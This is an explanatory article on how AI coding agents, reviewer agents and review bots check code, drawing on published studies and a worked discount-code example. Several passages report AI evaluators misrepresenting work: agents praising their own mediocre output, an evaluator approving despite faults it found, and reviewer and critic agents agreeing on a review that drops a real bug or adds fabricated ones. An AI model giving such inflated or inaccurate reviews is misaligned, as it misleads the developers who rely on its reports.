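# Self-review, reviewer agents and review bots for AI-written code

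## What a review loop is and what code review is for

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before it becomes part of the project. Michael Fagan first formalised the practice in 1976, with assigned roles, checklists and meetings. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how programmers replaced the meetings with mailing lists and then web tools over the following decades. GitHub, a code-hosting site launched in 2008, popularised the pull request, a proposed change that its author submits for review before anyone merges it into the project's main code. Reviewers read the diff, which shows the lines added and removed, comment on it, and approve it or ask for changes.

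The code's author is now often a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until it judges a programming task done. Language models can also review code, and developers have begun to combine the two jobs in a review loop. A model writes a draft, the same model or another reads it and lists what is wrong, and the writer revises it, once or several times. A review pass is one reading of the draft, together with the resulting comments or edits.

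### One change, from first edit to merge

Take an invented online shop. A developer gives an agent this request: customers should be able to use a discount code, and a code works up to and including its expiry date. The agent looks through part of the repository (the project's files and their history), writes a function and two tests, and runs them. The diff looks like this:

```diff
--- a/shop/discounts.py
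+++ b/shop/discounts.py
+def _round_to_cents(amount):
+    return amount.quantize(Decimal("0.01"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)
+
+def apply_discount(total, code, today):
+    if today < code.expires_on:
+        total = total * (100 - code.percent) / 100
+    return _round_to_cents(total)

--- a/tests/test_discounts.py
+++ b/tests/test_discounts.py
+CODE = Code(percent=10, expires_on=date(2026, 6, 30))
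+
+def test_valid_code():
+    assert apply_discount(Decimal("50.00"), CODE, date(2026, 6, 1)) == Decimal("45.00")
+
+def test_expired_code():
+    assert apply_discount(Decimal("50.00"), CODE, date(2026, 7, 1)) == Decimal("50.00")
```

Both tests pass, but the change has two faults. The first is a functional defect, meaning that the program behaves wrongly when it runs. A customer who enters the code on 30 June pays full price because the comparison should be `<=`, not `<`, and neither test tries that day. The second is a maintainability problem, which leaves behaviour intact but makes the code harder to understand or change. `_round_to_cents` duplicates `to_cents`, an existing function in `shop/money.py`, which the agent never opened. If the shop later adopts a new rounding rule, someone will edit `to_cents`, and discounted prices will still follow the old rule.

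GitHub's guide for human reviewers, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them*, lists both faults: new helpers that duplicate existing ones under slightly different names, and code that compiles and passes every test but is wrong. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They scored each pull request by the closest resemblance between a new function and an existing one, with a maximum score of 1. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.29 and people's 0.15. A model computed the resemblance and the data come from a single project, so the result supports little more than a tendency for agents to duplicate more code than people do.

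A machine can review the discount change at three points on its way to merge.

The earliest review is self-review, done by the model that wrote the code, in the same session. Once the tests pass, the agent rereads its diff against the request and fixes any problems it finds. The conversation still contains the request and every file the agent opened, along with whatever misreading led the agent to write the `<`.

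Before submitting code, the agent that wrote it (or the developer running that agent) can also give the diff to a separate agent to review. This is called fresh-context review if the reviewer is the same model in a new session, without the conversation in which the code was written, and cross-model review if the reviewer is a different model. The reviewer returns a list of findings, and the writing agent decides what to do about them.

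After the pull request opens, the project's continuous integration, a service that builds and tests every proposed change, reports a pass. A review bot, an automated tool, then posts comments on the same page as human reviewers. GitHub says its own bot, Copilot code review, has done over 60 million reviews. Finally, a maintainer, who has the authority to accept changes, reads the diff and merges it or sends it back.

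### What people get out of reviewing code

Programmers most often say they review code to find bugs. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared that expectation with actual reviews at Microsoft. The researchers watched and interviewed 17 people who review code, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of the programmers, and improving the code was the top reason for 39%. But 29% of the comments were about code improvements, such as clearer wording or the removal of unused lines, and only 14% were about defects. Most of the defects were small logic errors, and just five comments concerned security.

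The second most common kind of comment was about understanding. Reviewers asked what a change was for, and authors explained. Interviewees said understanding the change was the hardest part of reviewing. In the survey, 91% of programmers said unfamiliar files take longer to review, and respondents rated finding defects as the purpose that requires the most understanding. Bacchelli and Bird think this difficulty explains much of the shortfall in defects found. A reviewer who only partly understands a change can still comment on its formatting but may miss its defects.

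Review also spreads knowledge of the code. All but one of the interviewees mentioned that people learn from it. Authors hear about conventions and existing functions, and reviewers find out what is now in the codebase. Managers added that nobody should be able to make a change without someone else seeing it. A bot could catch both faults in the discount change without any colleague learning how discounts work.

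The most quoted figure about code review is that about 75% of the defects it finds do not affect what the program visibly does. It comes from *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009), which classified 388 defects from nine reviews at a software company and 371 from 23 student reviews. The paper defines a functional defect as one that may cause the system to fail when the code runs. It defines an evolvability defect, or maintainability problem, as anything that makes code less compliant with standards, more error-prone, or harder to modify, extend or understand. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (Beller et al., 2014) found the same 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two open-source projects. The split in the Microsoft comments is closer to two to one.

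The 75% is a share of the defects reviewers found, and reviewers miss some. The code had also been tested before review. The company's developers had tried out their features, and the students had run unit tests. Testing removes functional defects but not maintainability problems such as duplicated helpers, so maintainability problems make up a larger share of what reaches the reviewer. The ratio would be different for code that nobody had run. The industrial half of the data also comes from one company, and one researcher did nearly all the sorting (a second classified 95 of the defects and agreed on 82% of them).

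The value of these findings depends on how long the code will be used. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same thing, where adding a feature took 28% longer and fixing an error took 36% longer in the less well-structured system. For a script that someone will run once and delete, poor structure hardly matters. Mäntylä and Lassenius also observed that some structural problems are much harder to spot than others. A badly placed function is often visible in the code under review, but a reviewer needs to know the rest of the system to notice that new code repeats the intent of old code in different words, as `_round_to_cents` might. They expected tools for detecting this kind of repetition to be hard to build.

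### Why passing the tests is not enough

A test covers only the cases its writer thought of, and when an agent writes both a function and its tests, it can repeat the same misreading of the request in both. Even good tests written by other people miss things, and METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has tried to estimate how much.

METR started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a patch for each issue, and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether the patch is correct. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the grader. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus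 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would and did not know which patches came from a model. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

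The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it did not resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was verbose or did not follow the project's standards). Both faults in the discount change would fall under these reasons. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed at the core task. With Claude Opus 4, many issues moved from failing the tests to failing on code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved further, mostly in quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

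These numbers are for first drafts. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after review, and METR says it is not claiming a limit on what the models can do. The study is therefore a fair picture of the gap a review loop is supposed to close, though the models it tested have since been superseded. The maintainers could not use continuous integration, which may have made them more cautious, but METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems have leaked into training data, which would tend to raise the models' test scores.

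Tests can also reject valid patches. In a separate analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI notes that tests from real pull requests are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. METR looked for this problem in a small side sample and found it in one issue out of 27, so it accounts for little of the gap.

The 68% figure means that these maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had once accepted, though on average they rated them as 90% of the way to mergeable. Human verdicts are therefore an inconsistent standard for grading a machine reviewer.

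### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how good a reviewer is. Precision is the share of its comments that are right, and recall is the share of the real problems it finds.

Suppose a review bot leaves four comments on the discount change. One correctly identifies that the discount code stops working a day early. The other three are mistaken, including one that requests a missing-value check on a value that is always present. One comment in four is right, so precision is 25%. The change has two real problems and the bot found one, so recall is 50%. If its makers tune it to post only the comment with the highest confidence score, and that comment is the correct one, precision rises to 100%. Recall stays at 50% because the bot still misses the duplicated helper. A bot that objected to every line for every conceivable reason would reach 100% recall, but so few of its comments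 would be right that developers would soon turn it off.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because someone can read the comments and judge them. Measuring recall requires a complete list of the code's faults, which nobody has except for invented examples. Researchers often use the problems that human reviewers raised as a substitute. A machine then gets no credit for finding real faults that the humans missed, and the Microsoft comments suggest that humans miss many.

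### Who should review, and with what in view

People who build and use these tools disagree about whether the agent that wrote the code can check it, or whether the job needs a fresh session or a different model. They also disagree about how much of the reviewing people should do. GitHub, which sells a review bot, advises developers to run the bot first and treat it as "a prerequisite, not a replacement", arguing that only people know what nobody has written down, such as which past outage explains an odd-looking check. Kamalı and colleagues would go further and have reviewers supervise reviewing agents, with humans kept at the key decision points.

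The other disagreement is about how much a machine reviewer needs to see. A reviewer with only the diff could not establish either fault in the discount change. It would have to read the request to see that the `<` is wrong, and search the repository to see the problem with `_round_to_cents`. Human reviewers do refer to code outside the diff. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, matched the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests against the code that already existed in each repository, and found that 6.5% of the comments named something outside the change. The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. The odds of a comment containing such a reference rose by about a third for every tenfold increase in the number of code files, and pull requests by people showed a similar pattern.

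Giving a reviewer agent access to the whole repository does not guarantee that it will use it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) collected 1,962 concerns that reviewers had raised on 468 pull requests, then ran the built-in review functions of three coding agents on the same changes with the full repository available: Codex with GPT-5.5, OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents recovered between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. The changes were to instruction files, which are plain-language documents that tell agents how to behave in a project and that no compiler or test can check. Recall on ordinary code could well be higher, but missing context cannot explain a result that low.

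## Agents that review their own changes

Self-review is the easiest way to get a second reading of a change. The agent can begin as soon as its tests pass, without waiting for a colleague or another tool, and it already has the task context that a new reviewer would have to gather.

There are also reasons to expect a second reading to find faults. A language model writes each line before the later ones exist, but it can see the whole draft when it rereads. Some faults are also easier to spot than to avoid. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, asked models to write a passage using every item on a list of 20 to 30 words. It is easy to drop a word while trying to make the passage make sense, but also easy to find the omission by checking the finished text against the list. ChatGPT's score for covering the list rose from 44% to 67% after it reviewed and rewrote its own text.

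According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, developers who ran a Copilot review before opening a pull request cut the back-and-forth with reviewers by roughly a third, because they had already fixed trivial problems such as missing tests. The figure comes from interviews conducted by GitHub, which sells Copilot, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

### Draft, critique, revise, stop

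A self-review loop has four steps:

1. **Draft.** The model receives the task and writes a first version.
2. **Critique.** The model receives the task and the draft, with an instruction to find what is wrong. It may also receive outside information, such as test output.
3. **Revise.** The model receives the task, the draft and the critique, and writes a new version.
4. **Stop or repeat.** The loop ends when the critique finds nothing left to fix, when the tests pass, or after a fixed number of rounds.

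In Self-Refine, the simplest version, the same model `M` writes, critiques and revises the draft, with a different instruction for each step. If `x` is the task and `y_t` is the draft after `t` revisions, the critique is `fb_t = M(x, y_t)` and the next draft is `y_{t+1} = M(x, y_0, fb_0, ..., y_t, fb_t)`. Each revision prompt includes all earlier drafts and critiques so that the model does not repeat a mistake.

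A bad stopping rule can end the review loop while faults remain, or let it continue after the draft is correct, when each further round could introduce a new fault.

### Three early loops and their feedback

Self-Refine tested whether a model could improve its work using only its own feedback. Madaan and colleagues ran up to four rounds on seven tasks, two of which involved code. GPT-4 sped up 36.0% of programs with the loop and 27.3% without it. Its score for making code readable rose from 27.4% to 56.2%, though GPT-4 also helped with the scoring by judging which variables had suitable names. Both tasks involved improving a program rather than finding bugs. On maths problems, where the model did have to find errors, the score barely changed (92.9% to 93.1%). In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong,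 the gain was more than 5%.

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a function and up to six unit tests for it, then ran the tests. If any failed, it wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and used the note to try again. This raised the success rate from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, but lowered it from 80% to 77% on MBPP, a similar set. The results differed because GPT-4's tests were less reliable on MBPP. The loop stopped once all the tests passed, but the function was still wrong in 1.4% of those cases on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP.

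The same paper tested the loop with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% on its own, 68% with both tests and written reflections, and 60% with tests but no reflections. With reflections but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell when its code was already right and kept making harmful edits. Eight points is only four problems, so the sizes of these differences are rough.

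*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared several kinds of feedback on the same tasks. The simplest was a sentence stating whether the code was right or wrong. Richer versions added the results of failed tests, the model's explanation of its code, or an execution trace, which is a step-by-step account of what a program does as it runs. The model wrote this trace by predicting what each line would do, so it could differ from a real run.

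Real test results helped the model far more than feedback it produced by reading its code. When GPT-4 translated C++ functions into Python, its success rate rose from 77.3% to 90.4% with test results and explanations, but only to 78.4% at best without running the code. This setup favours revision, because the model could see all ten tests for each function and revise until they passed. The MBPP benchmark is a fairer trial, because the model saw one of three tests and the researchers kept the other two for scoring. On MBPP, GPT-4 improved from 72.8% to 80.6% with test results and to 76.4% without running the code. Codex, an older model, fell from 61.4% to 57.6% when it only judged whether its code was right or wrong.

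### Two objections from 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the reported gains came from stopping the loop with an answer key, which no real user would have. They ran the loop in two ways on question sets where earlier studies had reported improvements. In one, the loop stopped as soon as the model's answer matched the key. In the other, the model had two rounds in which to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

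| Model and questions | First answer | Loop with answer key | Loop on its own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

With the answer key, the model never revises a correct answer, so it cannot make one wrong. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed more maths answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The common-sense questions were multiple choice, so being told to guess again until right would raise anyone's score. GPT-4 answered 200 questions from each set, and its maths score fell by 13 questions. The score of GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, fell less, by between half a point and three points across three wordings of the review instruction.

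Huang and colleagues also reran Self-Refine's word-list task. The original instruction had not made clear that the passage must include all the words. When they added that requirement, the first draft scored 81.8%, well above the 67% previously achieved with review. A review pass then lowered the score to 75.1%. The task is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that faults are easier to spot than to avoid. A requirement that a team wants checked during review should also be in the original request.

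None of these experiments involved code, which a model can run. The paper describes code execution as a kind of outside feedback that does help, and two of its researchers, Xinyun Chen and Denny Zhou, also worked on Self-Debug.

But Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* that tests do not remove the difficulty altogether. They gave Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 programming puzzles with a full set of tests. After a failure, the model saw the error, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a repair. Because every repair requires another call to the model, they compared repair with using the same number of attempts to write fresh drafts.

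The gains from repair were modest and sometimes absent. On APPS, a set of interview and contest problems, GPT-4 did 5% better with ten drafts and one repair of each than with 20 fresh drafts. With two drafts and ten repairs of each, it did 3% worse than with 22 fresh drafts. Starting from varied drafts mattered more than repairing the same draft many times.

The weak point was the model's explanation of the bug. An error message can show that a function returned 50 when it should have returned 45, but not why. When human programmers wrote the explanations instead of GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Explanations from a stronger model also improved weaker models' repairs at every budget tested.

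This second result is more relevant to an agent working in a repository than the comparison with fresh drafts, because choosing among 20 drafts requires a complete set of tests, which a developer asking for a new feature rarely has. In the discount change, all 20 drafts could contain the `<` and still pass the tests.

### Reading the discount change and running it

The two faults in the discount change, the `<` that ends the discount a day early and the helper that duplicates `to_cents`, clearly show the difference between critique by reading and critique backed by running something.

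| What the agent does | Does it find the expiry-day fault? | Does it find the duplicated helper? |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns its two tests | No, neither tries 30 June | No, behaviour is unaffected |
| Rereads the diff against the request | Yes, if it notices "up to and including" | No, `to_cents` is not in the diff |
| Searches the repository for rounding code | No | Yes |
| Writes and runs a test for 30 June | Yes, if it expects the right price | No |
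| Changes `<` to `<=` and reruns its tests | It learns that no test covers that day | No |

A test for the last valid day would look like this:

```python
def test_last_valid_day():
    assert apply_discount(Decimal("50.00"), CODE, date(2026, 6, 30)) == Decimal("45.00")
```

The test fails on the draft, which returns 50.00, and the failure is hard to dispute. But an agent that had read the request as "before the expiry date" would write 50.00 as the expected price, so the test would pass and the fault would look like a deliberate choice.

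In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), an agent running GPT-5-mini wrote both a fix and a test meant to reproduce the bug for each of 433 real issues from SWE-bench Verified. It failed to resolve 166 of them. In 80 of those cases, the test did reproduce the bug but also accepted the wrong fix, so the agent stopped. In the other 86, the fix and the test were both wrong, which happened 1.87 times as often as it would if the two kinds of error were independent. Some of that excess is probably due to hard issues, where both the fix and the test are more likely to be wrong, but basing both on the same misreading of the issue would produce the same pattern.

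The agent can avoid part of this problem by changing `<` to `<=` and rerunning its two tests. Both still pass, so they do not check what happens on 30 June, however the agent understood the request. The agent can then reread the request to find out what should happen on that date. It still has to search the repository to find the duplicated helper.

### Self-review in current tools

Many teams write their expectations as a checklist for the agent. One example is SkillsMP's *Self-Review*, which is a skill (a file of instructions that an agent can load when a task needs it). The agent must first run the project's automatic checks and fix any failures, then read the full diff for problems such as unused code and unhelpful error messages. Next it must check coverage (which lines the tests run), and finally ask what it would flag if someone else had written the diff.

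The coverage step would not help with the discount change, because the two tests already run every line of `apply_discount`. A more useful item is the warning that a test is worthless if it would still pass after someone introduced a bug into the code. An agent that acted on this warning would try the `<=` experiment.

Cursor's *Reviewing and testing code*, a guide from the maker of a code editor with built-in agents, uses a discount-code feature as its example. Its sample prompt asks the agent to look for bugs, missing error handling and anything that does not match the patterns in a named pricing file. Naming the file is a good idea because it sends the agent to existing code. In the invented shop, naming `shop/money.py` in the prompt would give the agent a fair chance of finding `to_cents`. Cursor also has a button that runs a prepared review prompt after the agent finishes. The guide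 recommends tests, type checks (which catch mismatched kinds of data) and linting (automatic checks of style and common mistakes) to give the agent clear signals, but warns that tests may check the wrong behaviour.

GitHub says its Copilot coding agent reviews its own changes with Copilot code review and improves them before it opens the pull request. GitHub also offers Copilot code review as a review bot, so this falls somewhere between self-review and a separate reviewer. The agent also gets feedback from tools that do not depend on a model's opinion. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), it scans new code for security holes with CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, checks new dependencies against a database of known vulnerabilities, and looks for exposed passwords and keys. It then tries to fix what it finds.

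An agent can skip a checklist. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes a way to enforce one. When the agent calls a "finish" action to end its work, the software that runs it intercepts the call and passes the diff and a log of everything the agent did to a program called a critic. The critic returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below a set threshold, the agent receives a message explaining what is missing and has to continue, up to a maximum number of retries.

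The conditions can be simple. One critic in the paper rejects diffs that can't be parsed, and another rejects edits to ordinary code while the agent is supposed to be writing only tests. The invented shop could write a critic that blocks "finish" until the log contains a search for existing rounding functions. The agent would then have to search, but it could still draw the wrong conclusion from the results.

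### What newer models have changed

The biggest change since 2023 is that agents now routinely run code. An agent asked to review its own changes will often read, search and run tests again, so results for models that could only reread their answers apply less directly. AI developers have also trained newer models to work through a problem at length before answering, including checking and backtracking. Some of what Self-Refine did in a separate step now happens before the model writes its first draft.

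In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, GPT-5-mini resolved 61.7% of the 433 issues in a single pass. Five rounds of generic "review and improve" feedback raised this to 63.8%, or about nine more issues. Huang and colleagues saw losses instead, but this agent could run code. Its tests got worse, however. The share that failed on the buggy code and passed on the correct fix, as they should, fell from 72.3% to 66.7%.

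The paper's own method, CoHarden, did much better with the same limit of five rounds. The agent first writes a test that reproduces the bug, so that the test isn't written to suit the fix. After the agent writes the fix, a critic generates plausible but wrong variations on it, runs them against the agent's current and previous tests, and reports any that pass the current test but fail the previous one. CoHarden resolved 69.4% of the issues, and 78.9% of its tests were sound. It resolved 62.4% without the early test and 61.0% without the critic's feedback.

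CoHarden also helped stronger models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.8% when it wrote the fix and test together in the ordinary way and 78.7% with CoHarden, while GPT-5.4 rose from 70.0% to 76.2%. Leaked benchmark problems may inflate these scores, but they would affect both sides of each comparison. The extra checking raised the average cost per issue from $13.99 to $18.07 with Opus 4.5, and from $4.26 to $6.69 with GPT-5.4.

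## Separate reviewer agents and reviewers built on other models

The usual argument for a separate reviewer is that it isn't biased by having written the code. An agent that reviews its own diff still has the reasoning behind the diff in its context (the text the model can currently see), which makes the code look right.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran into this problem while building a system that writes whole web applications. Agents that graded their own work praised it even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also too lenient at first. It would find a real fault, decide that it was minor and approve the work. But the developers could correct this by reading its logs for verdicts they disagreed with and rewriting its instructions, which they found far easier than making the writing agent critical of itself. InfoQ (2026) quotes Prithvi Rajasekaran,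 an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, calling the separation of writer and evaluator "a strong lever".

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has Devin pass its changes back and forth with a second agent, Devin Review. Yan (2026) says in *Multi-Agents* that this works best when the two agents share no context beforehand. His explanation is that models make worse decisions as their context grows, not that they have egos to protect. A coding agent that has spent hours reading files and running commands has a very long context, while the reviewer starts from the diff and looks up only what it needs. The reviewer can also question an instruction that the coding agent followed, such as a user's request for an insecure design.

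Cognition reports that Devin Review finds an average of two bugs per Devin pull request, and that about 58% of those bugs are severe. Cognition doesn't report how many were false alarms, or how many Devin would have found by rereading its own diff, so the count is weak evidence that separating the reviewer from the coding agent helps.

A reviewer that starts clean and sees only the diff also can't check the code against the request. In the discount change, it can ask whether the `<` is deliberate, but the writing agent has to check the request for the answer. Cognition relies on the writing agent to filter the reviewer's comments in this way, to keep the two agents from looping or drifting outside the task. But if the writing agent misread the request, it may dismiss the question for the same reason. It is safer to give the reviewer the original request, word for word, without the rest of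 the conversation.

A separate reviewer can also take on one narrow job, such as looking for security holes or duplicated code. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) mentions a system at Ericsson, the telecoms company, in which four agents each cover one aspect of quality. The paper reports that developers there rated 96% of 206 findings correct and 69% of the correct ones (about 137) important enough to fix. That is high precision, but the figures don't show how many problems the agents missed.

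### Google's Jules critic

The simplest design has a single reviewer. Google added one to Jules, its coding agent, in August 2025. According to Google's *Changelog* (2025), Jules was using Gemini 2.5 to plan its work at the time.

*Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes how a critic reviews the patches Jules writes. The critic reads the whole patch and its description in a single pass, then lists what is wrong without editing the code. Jules revises the patch, and the critic can read it again. This continues until the critic has nothing left to flag, and Jules hands over its work only after that.

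One of Google's examples is a patch that passes every test but fails on other inputs, as the discount change does because of its `<`. Another is correct code that runs needlessly slowly. The critic might well have caught the `<` if the description mentioned the expiry rule. It would have been unlikely to catch the duplicated helper, because its first version could not call tools and so could not search the repository for `to_cents`.

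The announcement contains no measurements. Google did publish one for a later feature, a second agent that criticises Jules's plan before any code is written, used when no person will approve the plan. *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates but doesn't give the starting rate. A starting rate of 20%, for example, would fall to 18.1% if the reduction is relative, or to 10.5% if it is in percentage points.

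### Several reviewers and an aggregator

A single reviewer may approve a change without checking it properly, or list trivial faults and miss the serious one. Running several reviewers at once should make this less likely. If each of three reviewers had a 40% chance of noticing the `<`, and their misses were independent, at least one would notice it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). Copies of the same model probably miss many of the same things, so the real gain would be smaller. More reviewers also produce more false alarms, which someone has to sort through.

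In the Multi-Agent Review System (MARS), three reviewers read the draft without seeing one another's work. Each returns a decision to accept or reject, a confidence score, its reasons and a list of errors. A fourth agent, the meta-reviewer, reads the draft and all three reviews and issues one decision, with suggestions if it rejects the draft. The writer revises a rejected draft, and the process ends when the meta-reviewer accepts or after two rounds. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a version whose meta-reviewer was told to weigh the evidence instead of counting votes.

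In both MARS and the Jules critic, only one agent edits the code. Yan thinks this matters because agents that write in parallel make conflicting choices about style and unusual cases.

### How Adversarial Review works

Qiu and Gill's own design, Adversarial Review, has a writer agent, a reviewer agent and a critic agent that checks the reviewer.

The writer produces a draft, which stays unchanged while the other two discuss it. The reviewer reads the original request and the code, lists any bugs, and either approves the draft or asks for changes. A fresh critic receives the same material plus the review, and judges whether each reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. If the critic disagrees with the review, the reviewer writes a new one for the critic to examine. This inner loop ends when they agree or after five rounds.

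The outer loop then begins. The writer edits the code to follow the agreed review, and the new draft goes through its own inner loop.

The process ends only if the reviewer finds nothing wrong on its first reading and the critic agrees immediately. If the two argue before settling on approval, the draft still goes back to the writer.

In the discount change, the reviewer might flag the `<` and also claim that the code never rounds to whole cents. The critic confirms the first point and rejects the second by citing the line that does the rounding. The reviewer drops its second point, the critic agrees, and the writer changes `<` to `<=`. The reviewer approves the new draft and the critic agrees, which ends the process. This takes eight model calls, compared with three for a flawless first draft. Because the code is frozen during the discussion, the writer never edits it to address a complaint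 that the critic then rejects.

### Results on programming problems

Qiu and Gill built up to this design in stages and tested each stage on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming-contest problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every role. "Zero-shot" means the model wrote one answer with no review.

| Method | Agents | All 105 problems | 57 hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
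| Zero-shot | 1 | 77% | 35 solved |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 35 solved |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 solved |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 solved |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 solved |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 solved |

(The paper's text gives MARS 85% in one place, but the gains it quotes elsewhere fit the 82% in its results table.)

The first four rows are some evidence against the argument that separating the reviewer from the writer is enough. One separate reviewer did no better overall than self-review, and a second one did not help.

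Adversarial Review's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and with only 105 problems they would be wide. Taken alone, a score of 87% is compatible with a true success rate of about 79% to 92%, and a score of 77% with a rate of about 68% to 84%.

All the methods attempted the same problems, so any two can be compared more precisely by counting only the problems that one solved and the other didn't. Adversarial Review solved five more problems than MARS. Even if it solved everything MARS solved plus those five, which is the best case for it, two equally good methods would produce a split that lopsided one time in 16. Its ten-problem lead over zero-shot is better evidence, but how much better depends on how many problems only zero-shot solved, which the table doesn't show.

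The methods also differ in how much editing they allow. With one or two reviewers, the writer edited once. Under MARS the writer edited at most twice, and under Adversarial Review as often as the stopping rule required. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra rounds of editing, which might have helped even without a critic. A fairer test would have given the single reviewer the same number of rounds.

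### When the reviewer and critic agree too easily

Adversarial Review did worse when Qiu and Gill graded its review comments directly. They ran only the inner loop on SWE-PRBench, a set of 100 real pull requests, and had GPT-5.2 match its comments against those left by human reviewers. The score was F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). A bot with 25% precision and 50% recall would score 0.33.

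Adversarial Review scored 0.457, the lowest of the four methods compared. One reviewer scored 0.495, MARS 0.501 and two reviewers 0.503.

Qiu and Gill looked at individual cases to find out why. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three doubtful ones. The critic accepted them all and added another doubtful one, and GPT-5.2 marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In another, the reviewer approved the change, but the critic raised a bug that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the final review omitted the bug, which MARS had caught.

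They call this failure false consensus. The inner loop ends when the two agents agree, so either agent can end it by giving in. A developer who saw only the outcome would think two reviewers had independently approved the change.

To address this, they rewrote the instructions to require evidence for disagreement. The critic can now agree, disagree by citing code that contradicts the reviewer, or raise a concern that it cannot yet back with code. If the critic cites code, the reviewer must revise or drop its point. If the critic only raises a concern, the reviewer must find code in the diff that settles the matter and keep or drop the point accordingly. The reviewer must also add any bug it missed that the critic found.

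With these instructions, the score rose from 0.457 to 0.533, the highest of the group. But Qiu and Gill found the failures and measured the improvement on the same 100 pull requests, so the new wording may suit those cases better than others. They also did not revise the other methods' instructions, and a single reviewer that had to cite code for every complaint might have improved too, at a lower cost. The score also counts a real fault as a false alarm if the human reviewers missed it.

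The evidence rule works better for faults visible in the diff than for faults that depend on code elsewhere. A reviewer could support its complaint about the `<` by quoting that line alongside the request. It would struggle to support the one about the duplicated helper, because the rule requires code from the diff and `to_cents` is in another file.

### Results on real issues

Qiu and Gill also tried the procedure on SWE-bench Verified. They wrote it as a skill file for Claude Code, which still ran Sonnet 4.5 and had full access to its tools. Claude Code resolved 75.2% of the 500 issues with Adversarial Review, 72.6% with MARS, and 71.6% with neither.

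Adversarial Review resolved 18 more issues than plain Claude Code and used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge). This version used the older instructions, without the evidence rule. Its agents also reviewed a written plan before the writer changed any code, a step MARS lacked, so some of the gain may come from better planning.

Adversarial Review resolved an issue in matplotlib, a Python charting library, where clearing a chart also wiped the settings that hid certain labels. Plain Claude Code and MARS added code to restore the settings afterwards, in patches of 45 and 50 lines, and both failed the tests. Adversarial Review's reviewer made the same mistake at first, but the critic objected, and the writer removed the overly broad reset that was wiping the settings. The resulting patch took about 20 lines and passed.

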